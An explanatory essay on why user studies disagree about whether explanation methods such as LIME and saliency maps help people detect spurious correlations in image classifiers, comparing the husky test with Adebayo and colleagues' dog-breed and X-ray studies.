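# Why studies of debugging with explanations disagree

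## What the studies ask, and where their results conflict

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from examples. Its developers give it thousands of inputs paired with the right answers, such as X-rays with diagnoses, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. The resulting model is often accurate but almost impossible to read, because its rules are spread across millions of numbers rather than written in lines of code. Explanation methods are meant to help with this. They take a finished model and produce something a person can inspect, usually a coloured picture or a ranked list, as an account of what the model based an output on.

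One of the main uses of explanations is finding a model's faults. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) defines model debugging as detecting and fixing a model's mistakes, and describes explanations as now the default tool for it. He cites a review that counted about 46 explanation methods for images alone, and notes that practitioners have little guidance on which one to pick. Studies disagree about whether explanations help people catch a faulty model.

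In the thesis, a model is faulty, or has a bug, when its output f(x) differs from the true answer y by at least a tolerance τ that the user sets: |f(x) − y| ≥ τ. With a tolerance of $10,000, a model that prices a $100,000 house at $50,000 has a bug, and one that prices it at $95,000 does not. Two years earlier, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) had defined a bug more broadly, as a defect in the training data, the model or the input that makes the model give wrong outputs or learn a misleading association. The broader definition suits this subject better because a model can learn a misleading association and still give right answers for a long time.

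### The X-ray model and the hospital tag

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. An engineer receives a trained model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and is about to be used at a hospital. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in some of the images. Can an explanation method show her that the model is defective?

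The tag is a spurious correlation, meaning a signal that goes with the label (the right answer attached to each training example) but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo's thesis proposes measuring how strongly a signal correlates with the label in data from two places, and calling it spurious if the two correlations differ by more than a set tolerance. In his illustration, a tag might correlate at 0.8 with pneumonia in one hospital's chest X-rays and at 0 in another's, where no image carries a tag. A model that depends on the tag will do well at the first hospital and fail at the second. Somebody who knows the field still has to decide whether a signal is spurious, as the 2022 paper concedes.

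The usual test, accuracy on examples held back from training, will not reveal the problem to the engineer, because those examples come from the same collection and carry the same tags. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that sorts newsgroup posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It scored 94 percent on held-back posts but only 57.3 percent on new web pages about the same two subjects, not much better than guessing. The training posts still had their message headers, and a header word such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, appeared almost only in the atheism group.

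In controlled studies of debugging, researchers mostly plant faults in a model themselves so that they know the right answer. For instance, Adebayo and Muelly's group pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group and trained a model on the altered images.

### How the explanations are computed

The engineer has three families of explanation to choose from, and each gives her something different to look at.

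A feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance for the output. On an X-ray, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores form a heat map, or saliency map, over the image. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for "arthritis" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one.

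LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the image into patches, greys out random selections of them, runs the model on each altered copy and records the output. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more, and uses each patch's weight as its score. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near this image, π defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. A closer imitation usually needs a more complicated g, so the formula balances how accurately g imitates f against how easy g is to read.

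Concept activation works with concepts that the user names. In TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, the engineer would collect images with and without a tag and feed both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations, the numbers the network computes at that layer. The classifier's weights give a direction, roughly "more tag-like", and the method measures how fast the arthritis score rises as the activations move that way. The engineer gets this measurement only if she has already thought to test for tags.

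Training-point ranking lists the training examples with the most influence on an output. For a given X-ray, it estimates how much the model's error on that image would change if developers retrained the model with more weight on one training example. Retraining once per example would take far too long, so the usual technique, influence functions, approximates the answer with a formula. If the engineer starts from an X-ray with a tag and most of the top-ranked images also have tags, she has a clue that the model may be relying on them. She may not find this clue if she starts from an X-ray without a tag.

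### Faithfulness and usefulness

Suppose the heat map highlights the tag. For this to help, the map must reflect what the model actually uses (faithfulness), and the engineer must do her job better with the map than without it (usefulness). *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two links in a chain. A large literature covers the link from model to explanation, but the paper describes the link from explanation to human understanding as largely untested.

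Either property can occur without the other. A map might be perfectly faithful but look like random noise to everyone who sees it. Or a method might highlight any printed text in an image, whether or not the model uses it. With that method, our engineer would reach the right verdict about this model by luck, then reject a sound model.

Researchers can measure faithfulness without human participants. They can remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's output changes as much as it should. They can also use artificial data in which they know where the decisive feature is, and measure how much the heat map overlaps with it. Both measures are indirect, and Baer and colleagues point out that the two can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

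Testing whether explanations are useful requires participants and a no-explanation control, a comparison group that sees the same inputs and predictions without the explanations. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes such a test with fraud analysts. The researchers compared analysts who saw explanations with a baseline in which analysts saw only the prediction, and scored both against the transactions' recorded true status. The analysts did no better with explanations.

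Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to measure. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists three used in studies of non-experts: task performance, trust calibration (knowing when to trust a model and when not to), and people's own reports of their understanding and trust. The self-reports deserve the most suspicion. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of language models, found that users gave the highest helpfulness ratings to explanations produced independently of the reasoning behind the answer. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at catching wrong answers. People's sense that they understood an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is useful for debugging.

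Much of the literature measures whether explanations are faithful, in the hope that faithful explanations will also be useful. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tests what it calls a fundamental assumption of interpretability research, that more faithful explanations help people use models more effectively. Most papers that propose a new method do not test this assumption.

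### The conflict

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) contrast demonstrations in which explanations exposed a shortcut with studies in which practitioners and researchers struggled to find spurious signals using explanations. The demonstrations they cite are Ribeiro and colleagues' famous classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and work by Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) and Rieger and colleagues (2020). The studies they cite are Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), Chen and colleagues (2021), Chu and colleagues, the 54-person study that Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2020, and *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020).

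The studies in the second list gave people different tasks. The 2020 study had people judge models with planted faults. Chu and colleagues asked participants to guess the ages of people in photographs, with a model's guess on the screen. Some of them saw heat maps from a model with a planted shortcut, and those maps did not significantly lower their trust. This is relevant evidence, though nobody had asked them to look for a fault. Alqaraawi and colleagues had people predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture, and the saliency maps helped a little. Their summary of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describes people estimating the output of a simple linear model. Part of the conflict therefore comes from grouping these tasks together, since a person might fail to predict a network's next output and still notice that it relies on the background of a picture.

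Studies that ask the same question also get conflicting results. Adebayo's thesis cites a user study by Sixt and colleagues (2022), in which explanations helped people identify a model's biases no better than examples of its inputs and outputs did. Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses and that some methods may detect unknown spurious correlations after all.

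### Five candidate causes

Perhaps the methods explain the models incorrectly. If a heat map highlights the knee joint when the model relies on the tag, no amount of care will help the engineer. The successful demonstrations would then be cases where the method happened to be right. If so, a perfect explanation should help. Researchers can test this by building an artificial task in which they choose the decisive feature, then showing people a map that correctly marks it.

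Another possibility is that the attribution maps are right but people cannot use them. The 2020 study gives reason to suspect this, because its attributions did pick out the planted fault and participants still hesitated to reject the model. If the problem is how people read the maps, a program given the same explanations should detect the fault where people fail. If the program fails too, the explanations probably never contained the information.

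The studies also differ in who takes part. A radiologist immediately knows that a tag is irrelevant to a diagnosis, while a volunteer recruited online may not know what the tag is. If expertise explains the conflicting results, experts should do better than novices on the same task with the same explanations. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, complicates this prediction. An expert who already thinks well of a model may interpret an ambiguous heat map as clinically sensible.

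Sample size could account for some of the failures. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and it is lower with fewer participants. A study with a few dozen people can easily miss a modest benefit, and readers then take "no significant difference" to mean "no help". If small samples are the reason, larger studies with enough power to detect a worthwhile benefit should find one. If they don't, sample size no longer explains the failures.

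The remaining possible explanation for the disagreement is the task. If participants see a row of X-rays that all contain a tag, are told that models sometimes rely on tags, and are asked whether this one does, they need very little from the heat map. Adebayo and colleagues favoured this explanation in 2022 and ran a user study with blinded participants, who weren't told which fault might be present. If earlier successes depended on the hint, blinding should remove the benefit. The engineer with the knee model doesn't know which fault to look for either, so the answer matters a good deal in practice.

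The five possible causes can act together. Suppose heat maps help modestly, but only radiologists who have been told about tags. A small study of students who weren't told would report no benefit, a study of specialists with a tag in every picture would report a success, and both reports would be accurate. One failed prediction also doesn't rule out a cause completely. Baer and colleagues found that even fully correct explanations helped only some of their participants. This is evidence against unfaithful methods being the only cause, but it doesn't show how much they harm the people whom a correct explanation would have helped.

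## Two user experiments with opposite results

The best-known success in this literature is the husky test that Ribeiro and colleagues published with LIME in 2016. After seeing LIME's explanations, nearly all of their participants worked out that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow. The best-known failure is the 2020 study in which Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to judge several versions of a dog-breed classifier, most of them faulty. Those participants relied mainly on the classifier's labels and paid less attention to the heat maps. Both teams used photographs of dogs and planted a background in the training pictures, but their experiments differ in almost every other respect.

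### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME fits its weighted sum to thousands of altered copies of a photograph. For each copy, it randomly picks how many patches to keep, then which ones, and greys out the rest. It records the copy as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each visible patch and a zero for each grey one.

Ribeiro and colleagues then choose the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

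where z is an altered copy, z′ is its row of ones and zeros, w·z′ is the sum of the weights of its visible patches, and f(z) is the model's score for it. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) measures nearness. D is the distance between the copy and the original image x, and σ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. A copy with one grey patch counts almost fully, and a copy with most of the picture missing counts for little.

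LIME keeps only K patches, because people can't take in fifty weights at once. It selects them with Lasso, a fitting technique that pushes most weights to zero, and then recalculates the weights of the remaining patches. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 in their demonstration on photographs. They displayed the patches that raised the score and greyed out the rest of the image.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky a wolf score of 0.9. Hiding the dog leaves the score near 0.9, but hiding the snow lowers it to 0.3. The weights can reproduce this pattern only if those on the snow patches are large, so the viewer sees a picture of snow with the dog missing.

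Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no patch is responsible for the label, so LIME has nothing suitable to highlight. A model can also behave so irregularly, even on pictures close to the original, that no weighted sum approximates it well. LIME can estimate how good its approximation is and report that estimate to the user.

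They also tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words per review, so the words behind each prediction were known. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. In another test, the researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and a program simulating a user applied the explanations to identify which predictions depended on those words. It scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100 with LIME and between 81.7 and 94.3 with a gradient-based method, on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. But the program was given the list of untrustworthy words, and a real user would have to decide which words to distrust.

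### The husky test

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum classifier, to the output of an early layer. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

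The 27 participants all had graduate-level training in machine learning, because the researchers wanted people who already knew what a spurious correlation was. Each participant first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. Participants then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

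They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each person had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

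Thirteen more people named the snow in the second round, a large change for a group of this size. It is unclear how much of that change LIME caused, because the experiment had no control group. Everyone saw the pictures twice and was asked twice how the algorithm worked. Being asked again might have made some people look at the background, particularly since the two errors nearly reveal the answer. A second group that saw the plain photographs twice would have shown how many of the thirteen needed the explanations.

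The fall in trust is also a weaker result than it looks. Seventeen of the 27 participants distrusted the classifier before seeing any explanation, which Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples shown. The test also included no sound classifier, so a participant who becomes suspicious of any model after seeing an odd-looking explanation would count as a success, but would be a poor debugger in practice. The researchers acknowledge their small sample and present the test as a demonstration that explanations can give people insight into a classifier.

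*LIMEtree* (2020), a paper on a successor to LIME, raises a different doubt, which is whether snow was as important in the husky picture as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested. LIME's result depends on the colour it uses to paint over hidden patches, and one common choice is the patch's own average. Snow painted in its average colour is off-white and still looks like snow, so hiding it this way may barely change a model's answer.

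This objection weakens the case for LIME more than it weakens the husky test. The network examined in *LIMEtree* could answer "chihuahua", so it was not the two-way classifier that the participants judged. Ribeiro and colleagues also knew, without relying on LIME, how they had chosen their classifier's training pictures and how it answered on the 60 further photographs. But a user who didn't build the fault lacks this evidence, so it matters to them that a software setting can change the explanation.

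### Crowd workers and the newsgroup classifiers

The husky test was the smallest of three experiments with people in the same paper. The other two used the newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity, and their participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. These workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) notes that the three experiments measured success differently: by how often people chose the better classifier, how much a classifier improved as people edited it, and how well people spotted untrustworthy features before and after seeing explanations.

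In the first newsgroup experiment, workers chose between two classifiers. One was the classifier that scored 94 percent on held-back posts and 57.3 percent on new web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the other on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading headers and names. It scored 88.6 percent on the held-back posts and 69.0 percent on the web pages, so anyone who relied on accuracy on held-back posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

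Each worker saw six posts, with the six most important words for each classifier side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler "greedy" method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. They also compared choosing the six posts at random with using a procedure that looks for posts whose explanations cover many important words without repeating one another. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers.

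All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. Workers did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with selected posts than with random ones. Most said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words. The husky test doesn't test how to select examples, because the researchers picked the ten pictures themselves. An engineer with 50,000 X-rays has to decide which explanations to look at, and a random handful may not include the revealing one.

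In the second newsgroup experiment, researchers asked workers to repair the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten posts, with ten words for each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten people did this first, and the researchers trained a new classifier from each person's deletions. Five new workers then edited each of those classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a final round produced 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed, yet average accuracy on those pages rose over the rounds. A round averaged 3.6 minutes, so a complete repair took just under 11 minutes. With the selected posts, each sequence of workers deleted about 200 words, 174 of which were each chosen by at least half of the users.

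This is better evidence of usefulness than the husky test, because the outcome is a repaired model's accuracy on unseen data, and no evaluator had to interpret anything. It also shows that people without technical training can do useful debugging when the faulty features are words they understand.

Neither newsgroup experiment had a no-explanation control, however. The greedy method also produces explanations, and the accuracy figure that would have misled people comes from a benchmark without human participants. The closest thing to a no-explanation comparison is a study by Groce and colleagues (2014), which Ribeiro and colleagues cite. Its participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and did not notice the serious problems. This suggests that raw examples are not enough here, although those participants had a different task and interface.

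### Quality testers for a dog-breed classifier

Adebayo and colleagues recruited their 54 participants through the mailing list of a medium-sized North American university. More than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning, and the researchers checked participants' self-reported expertise with test questions. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. A short guide introduced the breeds and the interface, and explained that a heat map marks the parts of the image the model relied on.

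The model was ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, which the researchers had adapted to name ten breeds from 350 training photographs of each. Participants judged it in five conditions:

- a sound version, trained on ordinary photographs;
- a spurious version, trained on pictures in which each breed always had its own background, so that every beagle stood in a canyon, every pug on a highway and every Great Pyrenees in snow;
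- a version trained on randomly assigned labels;
- a version whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values;
- the sound version applied to breeds it had never learned.

Each screen showed dogs of four breeds, with the model's label and a heat map for each. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and none came from LIME. The researchers chose the gradient because many other methods build on it, Integrated Gradients because earlier debugging work had used it, and SmoothGrad because it is comparatively hard to manipulate.

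Participants then rated whether the model was ready to be sold to customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason, which could be a wrong label, a correct label, an unexpected explanation, an expected explanation, or an answer in their own words. Each person answered 21 such questions, plus one repeat to check that they were paying attention.

The paper gives these median ratings for three of the conditions:

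| Version of the model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last two numbers in the bottom row may be swapped. The appendix gives SmoothGrad a mean of 1.31 for that condition, but a median of 2 on a scale starting at 1 would require a mean of at least 1.5.

Participants firmly rejected the model with random labels, the model with the reset layer and the model facing unfamiliar breeds, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. This was sensible, since a tester who sees a classifier call a pug a beagle doesn't need a heat map to know that it isn't ready for sale. These three conditions therefore reveal little about the value of the maps.

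The spurious version is the informative one because its labels gave participants little reason to complain. They saw it on pictures that paired breeds with backgrounds as in training, so a model that relies on the background should still name the breed correctly. Each screen also showed four breeds on four backgrounds, so the pictures alone would hardly have revealed the pattern. Adebayo and colleagues report that the most common reason participants gave for their ratings was that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, and that a majority gave this reason for every method. Yet the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the model.

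The paper's summary is that people failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied on predictions. This therefore fits the other three faults better than it fits spurious backgrounds. With spurious backgrounds, most participants noticed something odd in the map, but many didn't consider it a good enough reason to reject a model that kept getting the breed right. Even so, with two of the three methods, the median was two points below that of the sound model.

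The results also depended on the explanation method. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the sound model and the spurious model. These maps seem to have made testers uncertain about a good classifier, an effect that the husky test could not have detected.

The appendix doesn't describe any group that judged the models without heat maps. Its control condition is the sound model, and participants saw maps for that model too. The study can therefore compare one kind of map with another, and a sound model with a faulty one. It can't show that the maps didn't help, because testers might have been more willing to sell the spurious model if they had seen only the pictures and labels.

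The conference reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' paper found other weaknesses. One observed that participants could apparently choose only one reason. Someone who had used both the label and the map would probably tick the label, since a wrong label is more obvious and less open to argument. The reviewer suggested allowing several reasons, or showing only pictures that the model had labelled correctly. A second reviewer thought the paper included too little about what participants knew, including whether they had any idea what the training data looked like, and called the user study "not quite thorough". The area chair, who weighed the reviews, was more favourable, praising the paper's strong empirical results, including the user study.

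Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the labels because the task was naming dog breeds, and most people can recognise a pug. They say it is unclear whether participants would do the same in a task where they have no expertise. A tester looking at an unfamiliar kind of medical scan, for instance, could not check the label by eye and might give the heat map more weight.

### Whether the maps marked the planted faults

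The testers may have missed the background because the heat maps did not reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this possibility without participants, using a smaller network trained to tell birds from dogs. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97 percent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

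The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two ideal answers. The strict one gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The looser one adjusts this using the map that the method produces for the background without an animal. They used a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and random noise scored almost 0.

The methods' scores depended heavily on which ideal answer they were compared with. The methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the looser answer, with the three from the user study at 0.83, 0.83 and 0.85. Against the strict answer, those three scored between 0.62 and 0.70, while two other methods scored below 0.1. One of these two, VarGrad, had the highest score against the looser answer.

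The looser comparison is also rather lenient, because its ideal answer comes partly from the method's own output. A method that highlights any busy background, regardless of what the model uses, could score well on it. All of these scores come from the birds-and-dogs network, but the testers judged the dog-breed network. The two networks can reasonably be expected to produce similar maps, but the paper did not report these scores for the dog-breed network.

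The maps often showed little evidence of the other faults. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 percent of the training pictures. For each mislabeled picture, they compared the map from a network that had learned the wrong label with the map from a network that had learned the right one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person looking at the map would have seen almost no sign of the mistake.

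Researchers reset a network's layers to random values, starting from the top. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers had become random, so these maps can't be used to detect that those layers are broken.

The fourth fault was giving a network the wrong kind of input, such as small pictures of clothing when it had been trained on everyday photographs. Some of the maps looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, even though the two sets of maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the visual similarity was 0.67 and the correlation between the rankings was almost zero. People judge maps by how they look, so they would probably miss the difference.

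Unfaithful or uninformative maps plausibly explain the failures with wrong labels and damaged layers. They are a weaker explanation in the case of the spurious background, because the maps did put weight on the background, at least in the network the researchers measured.

In the appendix, Adebayo and colleagues also test the two other families of explanation, again without participants. TCAV ranked the background concept in a way that could expose the spurious correlation. For 50 pictures with a planted background, 91 percent of the training pictures that influence functions ranked as most influential had one too. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such pictures were in the whole training set. To find wrong labels, a person working down the ranking would have had to check about 11 percent of the training set on average. They call both approaches promising but in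 need of much more testing.

### What differs between the two experiments

| | Husky test (2016) | Dog-breed study (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | LIME, shown as patches of the photograph | Pixel heat maps from three gradient-based methods |
| Model | Simple classifier fitted to 20 pictures, two classes | Deep network adapted with 3,500 pictures, ten classes |
| Fault | Snow behind every wolf | Four faults, including a separate background for each of ten breeds |
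| Pictures shown | Ten, with two errors that point to the snow | Dogs of four breeds per screen, on the backgrounds from training in the spurious condition |
| Participants | 27, with graduate-level machine-learning training | 54 from a university mailing list, over 80 percent with some machine-learning experience |
| Question | Do you trust it, why, and how does it tell the animals apart? | Is it ready to be sold, and for what reason? |
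| Outcome | Trust, and whether the person named the background | Rating from 1 to 5, and a reason, usually from a list |
| Comparison | The same people before and after explanations | Sound against faulty models, and one kind of map against another |
| Sound model included | No | Yes |
| No-explanation control group | No | No |

Several of the five candidate causes could account for the opposite results. LIME may have represented its model more accurately than the gradient methods represented theirs. It may also be easier to read, since a cut-out of snow is easier to recognise than a scatter of bright pixels, in which case the main cause would be the gap between faithfulness and usefulness. Expertise could also matter, though less than the contrast between specialists and lay people would suggest, because most of the 2020 participants had some experience with machine learning. Sample size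 alone is not an obvious explanation, because the larger study reported the failure, but the two studies measured different things and their numbers can't be compared directly.

The most underrated difference between the experiments may be the questions they asked. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people how the classifier worked, and counted an answer as a success if it mentioned the background. Adebayo and colleagues asked for a business decision. A tester who saw that the model was relying on the canyon instead of the beagle could tick "unexpected explanation" and still give the model a 3, since it had labeled every dog correctly. In the husky test, the same observation would have counted as a correct insight. Some of the disagreement between the two papers may therefore come from what each team counted as finding a fault.

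The two experiments differ in several ways at once, so any one of the differences, or several together, could have produced the opposite results. To find out which matters, researchers would have to change one and hold the others fixed. They could show the dog-breed testers LIME patches instead of heat maps, keep the heat maps but ask what the model was relying on, or give half of the participants no explanation.

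## Experiments that vary what participants are told about the fault

In both dog experiments, participants had to find the planted background themselves. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers, warned one group of participants about possible misleading signals and told the other group nothing.

A warning is the most obvious way to reveal the answer, but a task can also give it away without anyone naming the fault.

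### How a task gives away its answer

Naming the fault turns a search into a check. With TCAV, somebody always has to name the concept first.

Researchers can also give the answer away through the inputs they choose. A heat map can mark a tag only on an image that has one. Researchers who paste tags onto X-rays know which images to show, and by showing them they do part of the participant's search. An engineer working through a hospital's archive might look at fifty heat maps before she reaches a tagged image.

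A model's errors can reveal its fault as well as a hint can. If the model fails on exactly the pictures that lack the usual background, a participant can work out the fault by comparing right and wrong answers, with or without an explanation.

Some studies give participants a short list of possible answers. This makes the task easier because people only have to recognise the right answer, and even a blurry explanation may be enough to rule out the others. Researchers also choose how obvious to make the fault. A snowfield that fills half the frame is easier to notice than a slight change in sharpness.

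The husky test made the fault easier to guess in three of these ways: its photographs included snowy scenes, snow is easy to recognise, and the classifier's two errors pointed to snow. The experimenters didn't tell participants what the fault was, and participants answered in their own words. But asking how the classifier told the animals apart prompts people to look for a feature, and 12 of the 27 participants named snow or the background before seeing any explanation.

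Testers in the 2020 dog-breed study had no such help from errors. Adebayo reports in his thesis that the model with spurious backgrounds labeled 99.1 percent of its test pictures correctly, against 91.0 percent for the sound model, so a tester who went by the labels would have judged the faulty model better. This contrast fits the idea that studies report success when the task itself reveals the fault, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

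### Planting a signal and checking that the model uses it

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in three collections of images. The signals were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. One collection held 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which a model had to sort into five age groups. Another held 5,778 training X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and the third held photographs of ten dog breeds. Each signal marked a single class. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty.

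A model can ignore a planted signal, so the researchers needed to check that theirs had learned it. They defined a spurious score:

SC = P( f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here s is the signal, j is the class that goes with it, x is a picture without the signal, and f(x) is the class the model predicts for x. To calculate the score for the tag, the researchers take clean X-rays that the model does not label "pre-puberty", paste the tag onto each, and measure the fraction whose label switches to "pre-puberty". If 900 out of 1,000 switch, the score is 0.9.

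The study counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. For each condition, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the results.

The study calls a model "normal" based only on these three signals. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may contain other spurious signals, and that a normal model may have learned one of them. A participant could therefore have a good reason to distrust a normal model, but the study would count that distrust as a mistake.

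### Heat maps with and without the signal

The researchers used three measures to test the explanations without people, each scoring how similar two explanations are. For heat maps, they used the same visual measure as in 2020 and treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

Known-signal detection compares the spurious model's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that gives all the importance to the tag. A high score means someone who knows about tags and looks at a tagged picture will see the tag highlighted.

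The cause-for-concern measure applies when the user doesn't know the signal and has only clean pictures to inspect. It compares the spurious model's and the normal model's maps of the same clean picture. If the two maps look alike, the user can't detect the problem from the spurious model's map.

The false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map of a tagged picture with either the spurious model's map of the same picture or the ideal map. A high score on either version means that the normal model's map makes a sound model look as if it relied on the tag.

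These are the scores for SmoothGrad, the heat-map method that the researchers later gave to participants:

| Measure | Hand X-rays, tag | Dog photographs, tag | Hand X-rays, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.53 | 0.73 | not given |

For hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious model's map has a moderate similarity of 0.66 to the ideal, so an engineer who looked at the map would probably see the tag highlighted. But the normal model's map scores 0.53 against the same ideal, so it also gives the tag some importance even though the model doesn't rely on it.

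The scores distinguish the two models even less well on the dog photographs. SmoothGrad scores 0.76 when the model relies on the tag and 0.73 when it doesn't, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The plain gradient scores higher when the model doesn't rely on the tag (0.76) than when it does (0.71). Someone who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

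Guided Backprop has the best known-signal scores of the four methods, at 0.81 on the hand X-rays and 0.88 on the dogs. It also has the highest false-alarm scores against the ideal map, at 0.61 and 0.81. In the 2020 tests, its maps barely changed when researchers reset a network's upper layers, so it may well mark the tag because the tag stands out in the picture.

A clean picture has no tag for a heat map to highlight. The model still has to label the image, so it uses other features it has learned, such as the shape of the bones. It must have learned some, because the tag identifies only one of the five age groups. The heat map then shows a plausible focus on the hand, and it can be perfectly faithful without revealing anything about the tag.

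The cause-for-concern scores don't clearly support this point. Adebayo and colleagues read them as showing that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but SmoothGrad's 0.39 counts as weak similarity on their own scale. A low score means that the spurious model's map looks different from the normal model's, which should help reveal the tag. But the difference would not help the engineer much, because she has only one model and can't make the comparison, and because a map can be different without pointing to a tag that isn't there. The published tables also lack a baseline. Two normal models trained from different starting points might produce maps that differ just as much.

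The argument from the missing tag is therefore stronger than the scores, although Cardozo and colleagues dispute the paper's overall conclusion.

SmoothGrad's known-signal score falls from 0.66 for the tag to 0.20 for the background blur. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients show the same drop, and Guided Backprop falls from 0.81 to 0.13. The maps fail to mark the blurred region even though the user has everything she needs, since the pictures contain the blur and are explained for the class that goes with it.

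A plausible reason is that blur is a lack of fine detail spread over a large area, not an object or a property of any single pixel. The same problem arises when LIME is used to explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Even a map that highlighted the background would not show the viewer which property of the background mattered.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. For the blurred hand X-rays, another table in the appendix lists different values for what appears to be the same comparison under another abbreviation: 0.70 for the gradient, 0.84 for SmoothGrad, 0.49 for Integrated Gradients and 0.92 for Guided Backprop. For the tag, the figures in the two tables roughly match. The finding doesn't depend on these figures alone, since Adebayo and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues (2021) that found heat maps ineffective for signals people can't readily see.

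### Concepts and training examples

When the researchers tested for each planted signal by name on the hand X-rays, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also tested six anatomical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, and a radiologist marked the relevant regions in 325 images for each. For the tag and the stripes, TCAV's results distinguished the spurious models from the normal ones and did not wrongly indicate that the normal models relied on either signal.

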